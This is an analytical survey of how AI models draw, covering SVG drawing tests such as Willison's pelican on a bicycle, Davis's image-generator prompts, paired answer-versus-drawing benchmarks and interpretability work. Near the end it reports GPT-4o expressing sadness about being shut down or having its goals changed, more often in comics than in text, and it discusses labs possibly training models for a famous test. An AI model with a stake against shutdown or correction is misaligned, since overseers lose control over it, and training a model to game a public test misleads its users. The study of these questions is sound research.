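A language model without image output can draw by writing SVG code. For example, `<circle cx="30" cy="70" r="20"/>` is a circle with a radius of 20, centred 30 units from the left edge and 70 from the top. If that circle is the rear wheel of a bicycle, a frame tube has to end at (30, 70) to reach the axle. A tube that ends at (30, 45) stops above the wheel. A model that can explain how a frame joins the axles may still make this mistake, because it has to keep dozens of numbers consistent, usually without seeing the drawing. Later shapes also cover earlier ones where they overlap, so a pedal can be in the code but not visible in the picture. A researcher can find hidden shapes like this by reading the code.

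A chatbot may instead have its language model write a description, which a separate image generator turns into a picture. ChatGPT worked this way in 2024, using DALL-E 3. If the description is right but the picture is wrong, the error is not evidence about the language model's knowledge.

A unified multimodal model produces the picture itself and need not write a description that the researcher could inspect. Without one, the researcher may not be able to tell whether an error comes from missing knowledge, a tendency to draw things as they usually look, or poor control over detail. The model might also answer a question correctly but draw the same thing wrongly. Some benchmarks test for this by pairing questions with drawing requests.

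### Rabbits with four ears

The longest-running series of such requests comes from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. It began soon after OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, when Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) generated ten pictures for each of 14 prompts in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*. That October, *DALL-E is really lousy at body parts and object-parts* (Davis, 2022) reported results for ten new prompts, including a rabbit with four ears, an airplane with eagles' wings and a violin with strings but no bridge.

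In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2024) gave ChatGPT-4o these ten prompts and seven of Marcus's. If a picture was wrong, he described the problem and asked again, and he counted the prompt as a failure after three wrong pictures. He repeated the experiment in July 2025 and described it in a second report with the same title (Davis, 2025).

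| Run | System | Prompts with a correct picture |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 2022 | DALL-E 2 and other generators | 1 of 17, in two of four pictures |
| November 2024 | ChatGPT-4o with DALL-E 3 | 4 to 6 of 17 |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT-4o | 13 of 17 |

The range for November 2024 reflects three counts of failures in the same pictures. Marcus and Davis (2024) report 13 in *Don't Ride This Bike!*, and Davis's 2025 report gives 11. In his original notes, Davis marked five prompts as correct, some only arguably so, which leaves 12 failures. The disagreement is small compared with the later improvement, but it shows that the scoring depends on judgement.

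In November 2024, ChatGPT's replies to the violin prompt contained text that did not match the pictures. ChatGPT wrote that the strings now lay flat against the body, as they would without a bridge, but all three pictures were nearly identical and still had the bridge. Marcus and Davis blame the image generator, since the text matched the request. However, the text was not a reliable guide to what the picture showed. ChatGPT also described a rabbit with "four distinct ears" above a picture of a rabbit with two.

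Davis concludes that ChatGPT had improved very substantially by July 2025 and that, although it still got some pictures wrong, most of these were much closer to the request than before. It now drew the rabbit and the violin correctly on the first attempt. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 in March 2025 with image generation built into GPT-4o, so the comparison does not show whether the model's knowledge of rabbits and violins had improved.

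Four of the old prompts still failed. The airplane had eagles' wings in addition to its own, and the bicycle with orange pedals showed only one pedal. A cup full of holes still held its coffee. ChatGPT explained that such a cup would leak and offered to draw one with a solid inner liner, but the new picture showed no liner. Davis had pointed out in 2024 that the prompt did not require a full cup, so an empty one would have avoided the problem.

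The fourth failure was a bicycle without wheels, whose chain was broken. Davis comments that the AI apparently has "no idea that a bicycle chain is cyclic". That is a strong conclusion from one prompt. On many real bicycles, the rear sprocket comes off with the wheel and leaves the chain hanging loose, so photographs of a bare frame with a closed chain must be rare. A series of ordinary bicycles with broken chains would be better evidence. Marcus and Davis themselves had warned that it is dangerous to describe a system's errors in terms that fit human errors, especially based on a few examples.

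The three-attempt rule raises the success rate. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, about 66% of prompts (1 − 0.7³) would succeed within three attempts. The actual attempts were not independent, because the earlier pictures and complaints stayed in the conversation, and the complaints could supply the knowledge being tested. For example, after one bad bicycle in 2024, Davis told ChatGPT that the front wheel belongs below the handlebars and that the chain connects to the rear wheel. First attempts are therefore the best evidence of what the system can do unaided. In July 2025, about 11 of the 17 prompts succeeded on the first attempt.

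As of May 2026, Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* listed no later run. In 2022, Marcus had also used the example of a horse riding an astronaut, which generators then drew poorly. In April 2026, Willison (2026) shared a picture that someone had made with OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0, in which a horse rides an astronaut who rides a pelican on a bicycle. The system can therefore produce such a scene, but one picture that somebody chose to post doesn't show how often it succeeds.

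### A pelican riding a bicycle

The pelican in that picture comes from the best-known drawing test for language models. Since October 2024, Simon Willison has asked new models to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". In *Pelicans on a bicycle*, Willison (2024) explained that he chose this subject because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no such SVG files existed yet for a model to have learned from. He started with 16 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew the bicycle as two circles joined by a triangle and gave the bird a beak like a yellow banana.

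Pictures from image generators are not comparable with these drawings. In October 2025, OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini drew a convincing pelican and bicycle, apart from an extra arm with a paw on the handlebars. Willison called this a very different test in *159 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”*. The SVG that the language model GPT-5 pro drew on the same day was missing half the spokes on each wheel.

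Willison judges the drawings by eye, and he often asks a model to describe the result, which gives a rough measure of whether the drawing is recognisable. In September 2025 a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash described its own pelican as a person carrying a large yellow box. It described another of its drawings as a "pelican", but the words "A Pelican Riding a Bicycle" were written above the bird, so the model could have read the answer. A fair test would remove any writing from the drawing before asking for a description.

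The larger problem is contamination. Willison's reason for choosing the pelican no longer holds, because his collection and many discussions of it are now on the web. A company could also deliberately train a model on this request, since a good pelican attracts attention when a new model comes out. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark that keeps its test questions private, notes that researchers can sometimes detect contamination afterwards but cannot undo it.

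For written tests, the usual way to detect it is to search the training data for the questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) cuts each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, with a new string starting at every word, and calculates

*η* = number of strings that occur in the training data / number of strings

A question counts as clean if *η* is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious if it is in between. For example, if a question yields 40 strings and the data contains 34 of them, *η* is 85% and the question is dirty.

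This doesn't work for the pelican because Willison's prompt, at 45 characters, is too short to yield even one string. Shorter strings would certainly turn up on the web by now, but finding the request in the training data does not show that the model learned how to draw from it. Few companies let outsiders search that data anyway.

The alternative is to test requests similar to the famous one. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, argued that a company that trained for his test would get caught. If a model suddenly drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it to draw other creatures on other vehicles, and much worse results would show that it had been trained for the test. He also quoted an OpenAI employee's denial and pointed out that even the best models still drew the scene badly.

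### Eight animals and six vehicles

In July 2026 the programmer Dylan Castillo carried out this check systematically in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026). He combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). He kept the wording close to Willison's and asked seven models for three drawings of each of the 48 combinations, or 1,008 drawings in total. The models, each from a different company, were Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.7-Max.

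Software turned the code into pictures, and another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action from 1 to 5. Each drawing's score was the average of the three ratings. If a company had trained for the test, its pelicans, its bicycles or its pelicans on bicycles should be better than expected.

Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals and bicycles fifth of the six vehicles. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. The low rank doesn't rule out training on that combination, because pelicans and bicycles may just be hard to draw. The judge found a missing or disconnected part on two-thirds of the bicycles. Planes came last among the vehicles, partly because models often interpreted "plane" as a flat surface.

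To allow for difficulty, Castillo fitted a regression, which splits each score into separate contributions:

score = *L* + *C* + *P* + *B* + *X* + random variation

Here *L* is the general level of the company's model, and *C* is the difficulty of the combination for all the models. *P* is the model's own advantage on pelicans, *B* is its advantage on bicycles, and *X* is any further advantage on pelicans riding bicycles. *P*, *B* and *X* are each zero for drawings to which they do not apply.

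Suppose the seven models average 3.0 on the pelican on a bicycle, and one model is generally 0.4 better than the others, so its expected score is 3.4. If it also does 0.1 better than expected on pelicans and 0.1 better on bicycles, the expected score rises to 3.6. If its actual average were 4.2, *X* would be the remaining 0.6, which would be a sign that the model was trained on the famous request.

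Castillo found no convincing sign of this. The pelican effects ranged from −0.11 to +0.14 points. The largest effect for the exact combination was +0.35 for GLM-5.2, with *p* = 0.12. Random variation alone would produce an effect at least that large, in either direction, about 12% of the time. Only one result fell below the usual threshold of *p* = 0.05, an advantage of 0.27 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash on bicycles (*p* = 0.022).

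However, three effects for each of seven models make 21 tests. If none of the effects were real, about one result would still fall below 0.05 on average. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.002, and the Gemini result is far from meeting that.

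The lack of a clear effect is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the margins of error are wide, averaging about 0.6 points either way. That figure probably applies mainly to the exact combination, for which there are only three drawings per model, but the *p*-value for Gemini's bicycles implies a margin of only about 0.23. Training that raised only the bird's rating, by a full point, would raise the average of the three ratings by 0.33, which the experiment could easily miss.

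It would also miss training that all seven companies did to the same extent. The regression estimates each combination's difficulty from these same seven models, so a shared improvement would make the pelican on a bicycle appear easier without giving any one model an advantage. The combination's low rank makes a large shared improvement less likely, but not impossible.

Castillo also looked for signs that the models had memorised a particular scene. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, and no other combination did so every time. But 81% of all drawings with bicycles and 78% of all drawings with pelicans also faced right, as did 20 of the 21 antelopes on scooters. Repeated details were no more common in the famous pelican-on-a-bicycle scene than in others. For example, every drawing of a flamingo on a boat included a sun, and 38% of the otters on planes wore scarves.

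One judge gave all the scores, and Castillo did not check whether it would give the same ratings again. The judge also belongs to the same model family as GPT-5.6 Terra. A preference for that model's style should raise the scores of all its drawings about equally, so it would affect *L* but not the other effects.

### Why the grid cannot detect general training on SVG

The same reasoning applies to what Castillo calls "SVGmaxxing". Suppose a company trains its model on SVG drawings of all kinds and every drawing improves by 0.5 points. The regression adds 0.5 to *L* and leaves *P*, *B* and *X* unchanged, so the model looks just like one that is better in general. Training on many animals riding many vehicles would have the same result if it covered the whole grid evenly. Castillo considers this kind of training more plausible than training on pelicans, and says that Google openly does it.

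General training of this kind is fair if the goal is to measure how well a model draws in SVG. It is a problem when people treat the pelican as a sign of the model's overall ability, because the drawings can improve without any improvement elsewhere. To test for this, a researcher could request the same scenes in a drawing language that companies have little reason to train on. If a new model improved greatly in SVG but not in the other language, the gain would more likely come from practice with SVG than from better knowledge of bicycles.

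### Copying a figure and answering from the copy

A pelican on a bicycle has no single correct drawing, so somebody has to judge the result. Researchers can avoid this by showing the model a simple figure, having it reproduce the figure as SVG, and asking questions that it must answer from its own code. *Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2025) tried this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the original picture and from the model's own code.

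| Task | GPT-4o, picture | GPT-4o, own code | Claude 3.5, picture | Claude 3.5, own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count shapes | 13 | 29 | 42 | 33 |
| Count shapes of one colour | 78 | 44 | 78 | 78 |
| Read letters made of blocks | 26 | 11 | 7 | 11 |
| Count shapes by position in a grid | 26 | 19 | 26 | 11 |
| Match a shape to its incomplete version | 58 | 42 | 54 | 50 |
| Find a pattern in a noisy background | 11 | 0 | 56 | 11 |
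| Match an identical pattern | 83 | 33 | 94 | 41 |

Accuracy fell in 11 of the 14 comparisons. The cost of generating SVG limited the test to two pictures for each difficulty setting, so small differences mean little. For instance, GPT-4o's apparent gain in counting shapes would correspond to a rise from 3 to 7 correct answers out of 24.

The drawings contained ovals in place of circles, shapes at the wrong angle, and missing or extra elements. Kanade and Ganu treat such errors as a fairly direct record of what the model perceives, but the last row of the table gives reason to doubt this. GPT-4o found the identical pattern 83% of the time when it answered from the picture, so it must have picked up enough detail to tell the patterns apart. When it answered from its own code, it was right 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. Much of the loss therefore happened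 while it wrote the code or read it back.

A further control could separate these two steps. Software had produced the test figures as SVG, so the researcher could give the model the original code and ask the same questions. If the model answered well from the original code but badly from its own, the errors would come from copying the figure.

For the second step, *VCode* (2025) instead turns the SVG back into a picture before a model answers questions about it. Both people and models did worse with these pictures than with the originals. The drawings had therefore lost information that people also needed, so the answering model was not the only source of errors.

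Practice may also matter. *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs* (2026) trained models to write SVG as a step towards solving visual problems, then tested them with and without letting them see the finished drawing. Even without seeing it, they did better than models that had not drawn anything. The poor results of 2025 may therefore be due more to a lack of training in this use of SVG than to a fixed limit on what the models could perceive.

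### Eyes and wheels inside the model

A drawing alone does not show whether the model treats a circle as a wheel or has only learned that circles tend to appear at that point in the code. The model's activations can help distinguish the two. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) studied several of Anthropic's Claude models using features, which are patterns of activation that each tend to occur with one concept. A second network had extracted these features from the models' activations. Anthropic presents the results as preliminary.

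In Claude Haiku 3.5, one feature was active on the word for "eye" in several languages, on the eyes of faces made from typed characters, and on the lines of SVG code that draw eyes. The researchers had removed all comments from the code, so the model could not read the part's name in them. In code for a pelican riding a bicycle, features for "bike", "wheels", "feet", "tail", "eyes" and "mouth" were active on the code for those parts.

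The activity depended on what came earlier in the code. A small circle activated the eye feature only after a larger circle had established a face. In the code for a dog drawn by a person, the nose came before the eyes and did not activate a nose feature until the researchers moved its line after them. The move should not have changed the picture, since a nose and eyes do not normally overlap. The activations differed because a language model processes text in order, so the eyes cannot affect its activations at a nose that comes before them.

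This leaves open how much the features depend on where the shapes are in the picture. The model might have learned that two small circles after a large one are usually eyes, without computing whether they lie inside it. To test this, a researcher could keep the lines of code in the same order and change the coordinates so that the small circles fall outside the face. In one of Anthropic's examples, moving the code for a dog's mouth away from the code for its eyes made the mouth feature most active on the dog's red collar. The researchers could not tell whether the collar's shape or its position caused this.

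Tarng and colleagues also changed the activations while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was drawing. They gave the model the code of a smiling face and asked for a similar one. When they suppressed a feature linked to the word "smile", the model drew a frown, and when they suppressed it half as strongly, the model drew a straight mouth. Strengthening a feature for "cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle. These experiments are stronger evidence than the activity alone, because they show that features found in ordinary sentences can control the shapes the model draws. They test which parts appear and what form they take, but not whether the model can join a frame to two axles, which is where many of the bicycles go wrong.

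## Comparing what a model draws with what it answers

Researchers test a model on the same item twice, once with a question to answer in words and once with a request for a picture, to find out whether it has learned more than its drawings show. This paired test suits unified multimodal models, which can produce both text and images. For each item, the model can be right in both formats, only in words, only in the drawing, or in neither.

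### The generative AI paradox

The best-known claim of this kind is that models can produce more than they understand. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued that people nearly always have to understand a kind of work before they can produce it at an expert level, while generative models learn to produce it directly and so may lack the understanding. They gave models tasks that could be done either by generating an output or by choosing the right one from several candidates, and they also asked models questions about what they had generated. With text, models such as GPT-4 often matched or beat people at generating outputs but did worse than people at choosing outputs and answering questions.

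The evidence from pictures was weaker because few models in 2023 could both draw pictures and choose among them. Midjourney drew, while other models, such as CLIP, chose. A gap in performance between two separately trained models cannot show that either one fails to understand its own work.

The paradox is also a claim about models relative to people. A model might be better at drawing but worse at answering than most people, yet still answer more items correctly than it draws correctly. A paired test without human participants therefore can't show whether the paradox holds.

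### How GapEval builds a pair

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, introduced GapEval, a paired test with 646 items. Each item has two instructions that should require the same information, and many also include a picture. There are four categories:

- World knowledge. The question asks which animal is common in cancer research because of its genetic similarity to humans, and the drawing request is for a picture of that animal.
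- Counting. A picture shows, for example, three ducks and two birds, and the model has to swap the numbers. It can't succeed by copying the picture.
- Following instructions. The model describes a kitchen scene as it would look without the fruit knife, or produces the picture without the knife.
- Reasoning. This includes physics, logic and exam questions.

GPT-5-mini marks each response right or wrong, using a reference answer and a reference picture. A drawing passes if it shows the main subject and the required facts, whatever its style, but a near copy of the reference picture fails. The results are averages over ten runs of each request.

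Some questions and their paired drawing requests do not test the same knowledge. One item concerns a U-shaped tube of water with wind blowing over its right side. To answer the question, a model must predict what happens to the water. The drawing request includes the answer, that the water rises on the right, so a model can draw the correct picture without knowing the physics.

### What two accuracies hide

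Suppose that a model gets the following results on 100 invented items.

| | Drawing right | Drawing wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| Answer wrong | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The model is right on 80 of the 100 items when it answers in words and on 60 when it draws. The answer and the drawing disagree on 30 items, with only the answer right on 25 and only the drawing right on 5. The same accuracies could produce as few as 20 disagreements, if both are right on 60 items and the drawing is never right alone, or as many as 60, if both are right on only 40 items and never both wrong.

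The share of items a model gets right both ways is most useful when compared with the share expected by chance. If success in words and success in drawing were unrelated, the invented model would be right both ways on about 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the items. It is right both ways on 55%, so the two abilities are somewhat related.

### The Gap Score

Wang and colleagues summarise the difference in a Gap Score from 0 to 100, where lower is better. It uses item response theory, a method from the scoring of exams. Each model has one ability, *θ*, for words and another for drawings, and its chance of success is

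*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *β*))

where *β* is the difficulty of the format. The fitting procedure also pulls each model's abilities towards the average of all the models. Without that step, and with *β* set to zero, ability is simply ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the accuracy. The invented model then has an ability of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in words and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in drawings. The difference, Δ, is 0.98, and the next step squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

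*G* = |Δ| / (1 + |Δ|) = 0.98/1.98 = 0.495

A final correction is supposed to reward consistent success and penalise shared failure:

logit(*G*′) = logit(*G*) + 2*f* − 2*s*

Here logit(*G*) means ln(*G*/(1 − *G*)), *f* is the share of items the model gets wrong in both drawing and answering, and *s* is the share it gets right in both. With *f* = 0.15 and *s* = 0.55, the correction is −0.8, which lowers the Gap Score from about 50 to 31.

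The correction does not measure consistency, because *s* − *f* always equals the sum of the two accuracies minus one, which here is 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4. The alternative tables with 20 and 60 disagreements therefore also get a Gap Score of 31. When the two penalties have equal weight, as they do by default, the score depends only on the two accuracies and omits the information that makes a paired test worthwhile.

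Penalising shared failure also makes some high Gap Scores misleading. The model EMU3.5 got 3% of the counting items right in words and none in drawings. Its Gap Score for counting is 93, even though its answers and drawings disagreed on only 3% of the items.

### Results by model

The table gives percentages for six of the eleven unified models that Wang and colleagues tested, all from 2025. The overall Gap Score is the average over the four categories.

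| | Knowledge: words | Knowledge: drawing | Knowledge: both | Reasoning: words | Reasoning: drawing | Reasoning: both | Overall Gap Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 96 | 68 | 67 | 73 | 56 | 51 | 51 |
| OneCAT | 88 | 63 | 57 | 21 | 2 | 1 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 95 | 63 | 59 | 61 | 31 | 13 | 63 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 93 | 93 | 88 | 37 | 1 | 1 | 63 |
| BAGEL | 88 | 59 | 52 | 36 | 5 | 2 | 72 |
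| OmniGen2 | 86 | 36 | 30 | 17 | 4 | 1 | 89 |

Answers in words were more accurate than drawings in 40 of the 44 comparisons across all models and categories. The phrase "generative AI paradox" suggests the reverse, but this result doesn't refute the paradox, because GapEval has no scores for people, and most people could also name a mouse more reliably than they could draw one.

The clearest sign of a weak connection between answering and drawing comes from BAGEL's results on following instructions. It answered 59% of the items correctly and drew 76% correctly. If the two were unrelated, it would get both right on about 45% of the items, and it did so on 46%. A correct answer from BAGEL was therefore almost no help in predicting whether it would draw the same item correctly. GPT-Image-1 was more consistent in the reasoning category, where it got both right on 51% of the items, compared with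 41% expected by chance.

OmniGen2 drew 56% of the instruction items correctly but described only 10% correctly. The gap may have more to do with the task than with the model's knowledge. In the fruit knife example, one incorrect answer describes the original kitchen with the knife still there. A model that describes the original picture instead of the changed one will answer incorrectly even if it can draw the change.

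Some of the published figures need caution. For UniPic2, the paper lists 7.9% of the reasoning items as right both as answers and as drawings, but only 3.9% as right as drawings, which is impossible. BAGEL and OneCAT have similar accuracies in world knowledge, but their Gap Scores for that category are 57 and 33, a larger difference than the published formula can produce from those accuracies. The GPT-Image-1 row may compare two different models, since the paper's examples pair GPT-Image-1's pictures with text from GPT-5-mini, which is also the judge.

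### Why a wrong picture need not mean missing knowledge

A model can have the relevant fact and still draw an incorrect picture, because it controls detail poorly or tends to draw the usual number of parts. In many unified models, the fact also has to pass from a language component to an image generator, and it can be lost in that step.

*GIR-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested for this kind of loss with 300 animals, plants and places. The models had to recognise each one in photographs and draw it from a description that did not name it. BAGEL recognised 94% of them, and BLIP3o-NEXT 97%. Their drawings had an average similarity of only 0.30 and 0.26 to reference photographs, as measured by the image network DINOv3. The drawing scores can't be subtracted from the recognition scores, because recognition was scored as a share of correct answers and drawing as a similarity between pictures.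 Even a correct drawing of an animal would score below 1 if it showed a different side of the animal from the photograph.

In a second comparison, which keeps the scale the same, Li and colleagues requested each picture once by name and once by description. For example, they requested "Charging Bull" by name and then as the sculpture that Arturo Di Modica cast in 1989 and that stands near New York's stock exchange. Every model did worse with the description, so the models could draw many of these things better than their results with descriptions suggested.

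This still leaves open whether the model identified the sculpture but failed to draw it, or never identified it. A model can recognise the bull in a photograph without being able to identify who cast it. The missing control is to give the model the same description and ask for the name in words.

One example comes close to that control. BAGEL can write out its reasoning before it draws. Given an indirect description of a famous phrase, it correctly identified the phrase as "I Have a Dream" and added it to the request, but the picture did not contain the words. When the researchers submitted BAGEL's expanded request as a new prompt, the words appeared. BAGEL could identify the phrase and could draw it, so the failure must have occurred between those two steps.

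Li and colleagues suggest three causes: the reasoning stays within the language component, the connection to the generator is too narrow to carry all the results of that reasoning, and training data rarely show how to work out a picture in steps. They did not test these causes separately. Reasoning in words before drawing helps with some requests. One example is a request for a picture of ducks and dogs with four animals and ten legs in total, which means three ducks and one dog. When BAGEL reasoned first, its accuracy on such problems rose from 6% to 25%, but its score on pictures with text fell from 0.16 to 0.12.

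Wang and colleagues trained three models on false associations, such as calling a microwave oven a rice cooker, using either questions or drawing requests. Training on one format changed responses in that format but had little effect on the other. They conclude that the models store the knowledge for the two tasks separately. A simpler explanation is that the models learned a new label for pictures of microwave ovens, which need not change what they draw.

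### Detail that the answering side does not use

A model can also have information available for drawing that is missing from its answers. Many unified models use two encoders for an input picture. They answer questions with an encoder trained to match pictures with text, which favours the picture's general content, and generate or edit with one that usually preserves more of the information needed to rebuild the picture.

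In *What Generation Knows*, Ru, Lian and colleagues (October 2026) compared the two encodings in six models, including BAGEL, Janus-Pro and Show-o2. They used 2,084 pairs of pictures that differ in one small respect: an object, an attribute, the number of objects or their arrangement. For each pair, they measured how much each encoding changed in the area where it changed most. As a control, they altered the same part of the picture by the same average amount without changing its content, for instance by adjusting the brightness or smoothing it. They counted a response as strong if the change in content had more than twice the effect of the control.

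On average, 28.2% of the pairs produced a strong response only on the generating side, and 2.5% only on the answering side. The generating side was ahead for every model and every kind of change. Its advantage shrank when the researchers cut the pictures into small blocks and shuffled them, so it depended partly on their layout.

The control may be too weak, because adjusting the brightness leaves outlines in place, while replacing an object changes them. An encoder built to reconstruct pictures could respond strongly to any new outline, even one that doesn't change the content. Redrawing the same object with a different surface pattern would be a better control for changes of object.

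These results don't contradict GapEval, because they concern how a model encodes a picture it receives, not what it draws. A model might preserve the exact shape of a mouse's ear when it edits a photograph and still fail to draw a mouse when asked for an "animal common in cancer research".

To test whether a model could use the extra detail in its answers, Ru and colleagues added a component that lets the language model retrieve information from the generating side. They trained three models with this component and compared them with versions trained on the same data without it. The models with the component did better in all 15 comparisons, with average gains of 3.6 to 6.0 points depending on the model. Some of this gain could come from the additional trainable parts. Giving the same component the answering side's own encoding instead would show how much.

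The architecture also affects how much the two abilities support each other. In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) trained small models on answering, drawing or both. When all text and pictures passed through the same layers, training on both tasks improved answers about pictures but made drawings worse. When all pictures passed through a separate branch, training on both had the opposite effect. A third design used a separate branch only for the picture being generated, and neither ability got worse. That model also received extra training in reconstructing partly hidden pictures, so the architecture may not be the only reason for the result.

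### Does drawing help a model answer?

*When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Zhu, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether unified models benefit from sketching a problem before solving it, as people often do. The six kinds of puzzle included mazes, the box-pushing game Sokoban and a task called Path, in which the model lists the letters along a winding line. A program checked every solution.

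In the simplest method, the model redraws the puzzle with a grid and coordinates, then uses its drawing to solve the puzzle. The researchers also supplied a correct version of the grid to test whether errors came from drawing poorly or from using drawings poorly. The table shows the percentage of easy puzzles solved with no drawing, with the model's own drawing and with the supplied one.

| | BAGEL, none | BAGEL, own | BAGEL, supplied | LongCat-Next, none | LongCat-Next, own | LongCat-Next, supplied |
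|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5 | 0 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Sokoban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Path | 5 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Onet (matching pairs) | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 5 | 60 |
| Parking | 5 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Klotski (sliding blocks) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is usually understanding, because most open models failed even when given correct drawings. They point out that a model did worse with its own drawing than with the supplied one in only 12 of 48 comparisons, which covered eight open models and six puzzles. But in 28 of the 48, the model solved nothing with either drawing, so the supplied drawing was better in 12 of the remaining 20. The models that could solve some of the puzzles were therefore often held back by their drawings as well. Google's Nano Banana 2 solved 25% of the easy Path puzzles without a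 drawing, 50% with its own and 90% with the supplied one.

In the 28 double failures, a correct grid was not enough for the models to solve the maze. They may have misread the grid, or they may have read it correctly and failed at planning. A useful control would be to ask the model for the coordinates of the walls. If it listed them correctly and still failed to solve the maze, the problem would be planning.

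A model can do worse with a wrong drawing than with none. The researchers gave a series of Qwen models easy mazes along with pictures of different quality. The strongest model, Qwen3.6-Plus, solved 70% of the mazes without an extra picture, 60% with random noise and 15% with a drawing of a different maze. It solved 83% with drawings by Nano Banana 2 and 100% with correct drawings. A plausible drawing of the wrong maze does more harm than noise, which contains nothing to follow, because it leads the model to the wrong route.

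Another method has the model draw the puzzle again after every move. Early results were good for some models, but accuracy stayed surprisingly high when noise replaced the drawings. This happened because the procedure ran for exactly as many steps as the shortest solution, which revealed when to stop, as the questioner's head movement did for the horse Clever Hans. Once the models had to determine when to stop, Show-o2's score on easy parking puzzles fell from 57% to 0.

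### Errors of automatic judges

A program can check the solution to a puzzle, but most drawings need a judge. GapEval's judge agreed with people on 92% of 200 sample responses. A paired test uses two verdicts per item, so one wrong verdict can create a false disagreement. If the judge makes independent errors 8% of the time, a model whose answers and drawings always agreed would still appear inconsistent on 2 × 0.08 × 0.92, or about 15%, of the items. In the invented example, such errors could account for as many as half of the 30 disagreements.

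Wang and colleagues repeated the scoring with Gemini 3 Flash, and the two judges' Gap Scores correlated at 0.97 across models. The ranking therefore depends little on the choice of judge, but the verdicts could still be wrong, because both judges use the same reference answers and may make the same mistakes. In the cancer research item, for example, the reference is "mouse", and the judge marked "rats" wrong, although laboratories use rats too. In another published example, the judge's explanation correctly describes the fruit knife as still in the picture, but the recorded result is "True".

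To avoid such problems, Li and colleagues mostly replaced the judge with more specific measurements. In their two examples, a general judge accepted a drawing of the Lotus Temple in Delhi with clear structural errors and rejected a picture with exactly the right pens and pencils. For counting, they use a detector to list the objects in the picture and compare the numbers with the correct ones. For text, they calculate the share of the required words that appear, so a picture with "Just it" instead of "Just do it" would score two thirds.

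These measurements are easier to check, but they can also be wrong. The detector, InternVL3.5, is a vision-language model, and such models often miscount objects in unusual pictures. The similarity measure can give a low score to a correct drawing in an unfamiliar style. A researcher who can check only some items by hand should include many where the answer and the drawing seem to disagree, since one wrong verdict can create an apparent disagreement. The sample should also include some apparent agreements, because a wrongly accepted drawing can hide a real disagreement.

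## Asking a model to draw itself

A researcher can check a model's drawing of a mouse against a real mouse, but has nothing comparable for checking a drawing of how the model would feel about being shut down. Researchers therefore treat self-depictions as evidence about a model's dispositions (its stable tendencies to respond in certain ways) rather than its knowledge. A disposition towards shutdown should persist when researchers change unrelated parts of the request, such as by asking for a letter instead of a comic.

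### Sadness in text, images and comics

In April 2025, soon after GPT-4o gained built-in image generation, Daniel Tan and a co-author who writes as eggsyntax published *Show, not tell* on the forum LessWrong. They asked GPT-4o how it would respond if OpenAI changed its goals or shut it down, and had it answer in ordinary text, an image containing text, or a comic. GPT-4o expressed sadness about shutdown in 2 of 12 text responses, 9 of 12 images of text and 11 of 12 comics.

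Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between text and comics. Together the two formats had 13 sad responses out of 24. If the format made no difference, the probability that at least 11 of the 13 would be comics is

[C(12, 11) × C(12, 2) + C(12, 12) × C(12, 1)] / C(24, 13) = (792 + 12) / 2,496,144 ≈ 0.0003

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. This is a one-sided Fisher test. For images of text against ordinary text, it gives about 0.006. For comics against images of text, it gives about 0.3, so there is no clear sign that comic panels add anything once the words are in an image.

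The test assumes that the responses are independent, but they were repeated samples from a few prompts. If each format had three wordings and GPT-4o always gave the same answer to the same wording, twelve responses would amount to three observations. Even a perfect split, three out of three against none out of three, would then have a probability of 0.05. The evidence is therefore weaker than 0.0003 suggests, and it concerns one model from early 2025. A small probability also doesn't show what caused the difference.

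### Safety training, role-play or format

OpenAI may have given GPT-4o less safety training on images than on text. Chat models learn to deny having feelings from a fairly small set of examples, as *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) showed for the open language model OLMo 2. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a web collection similar to the one OLMo 2 first learned from. It occurs about 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens in the example conversations later used to turn OLMo 2 into an assistant. If GPT-4o had few such examples for images, its pictures might lack the usual denial.

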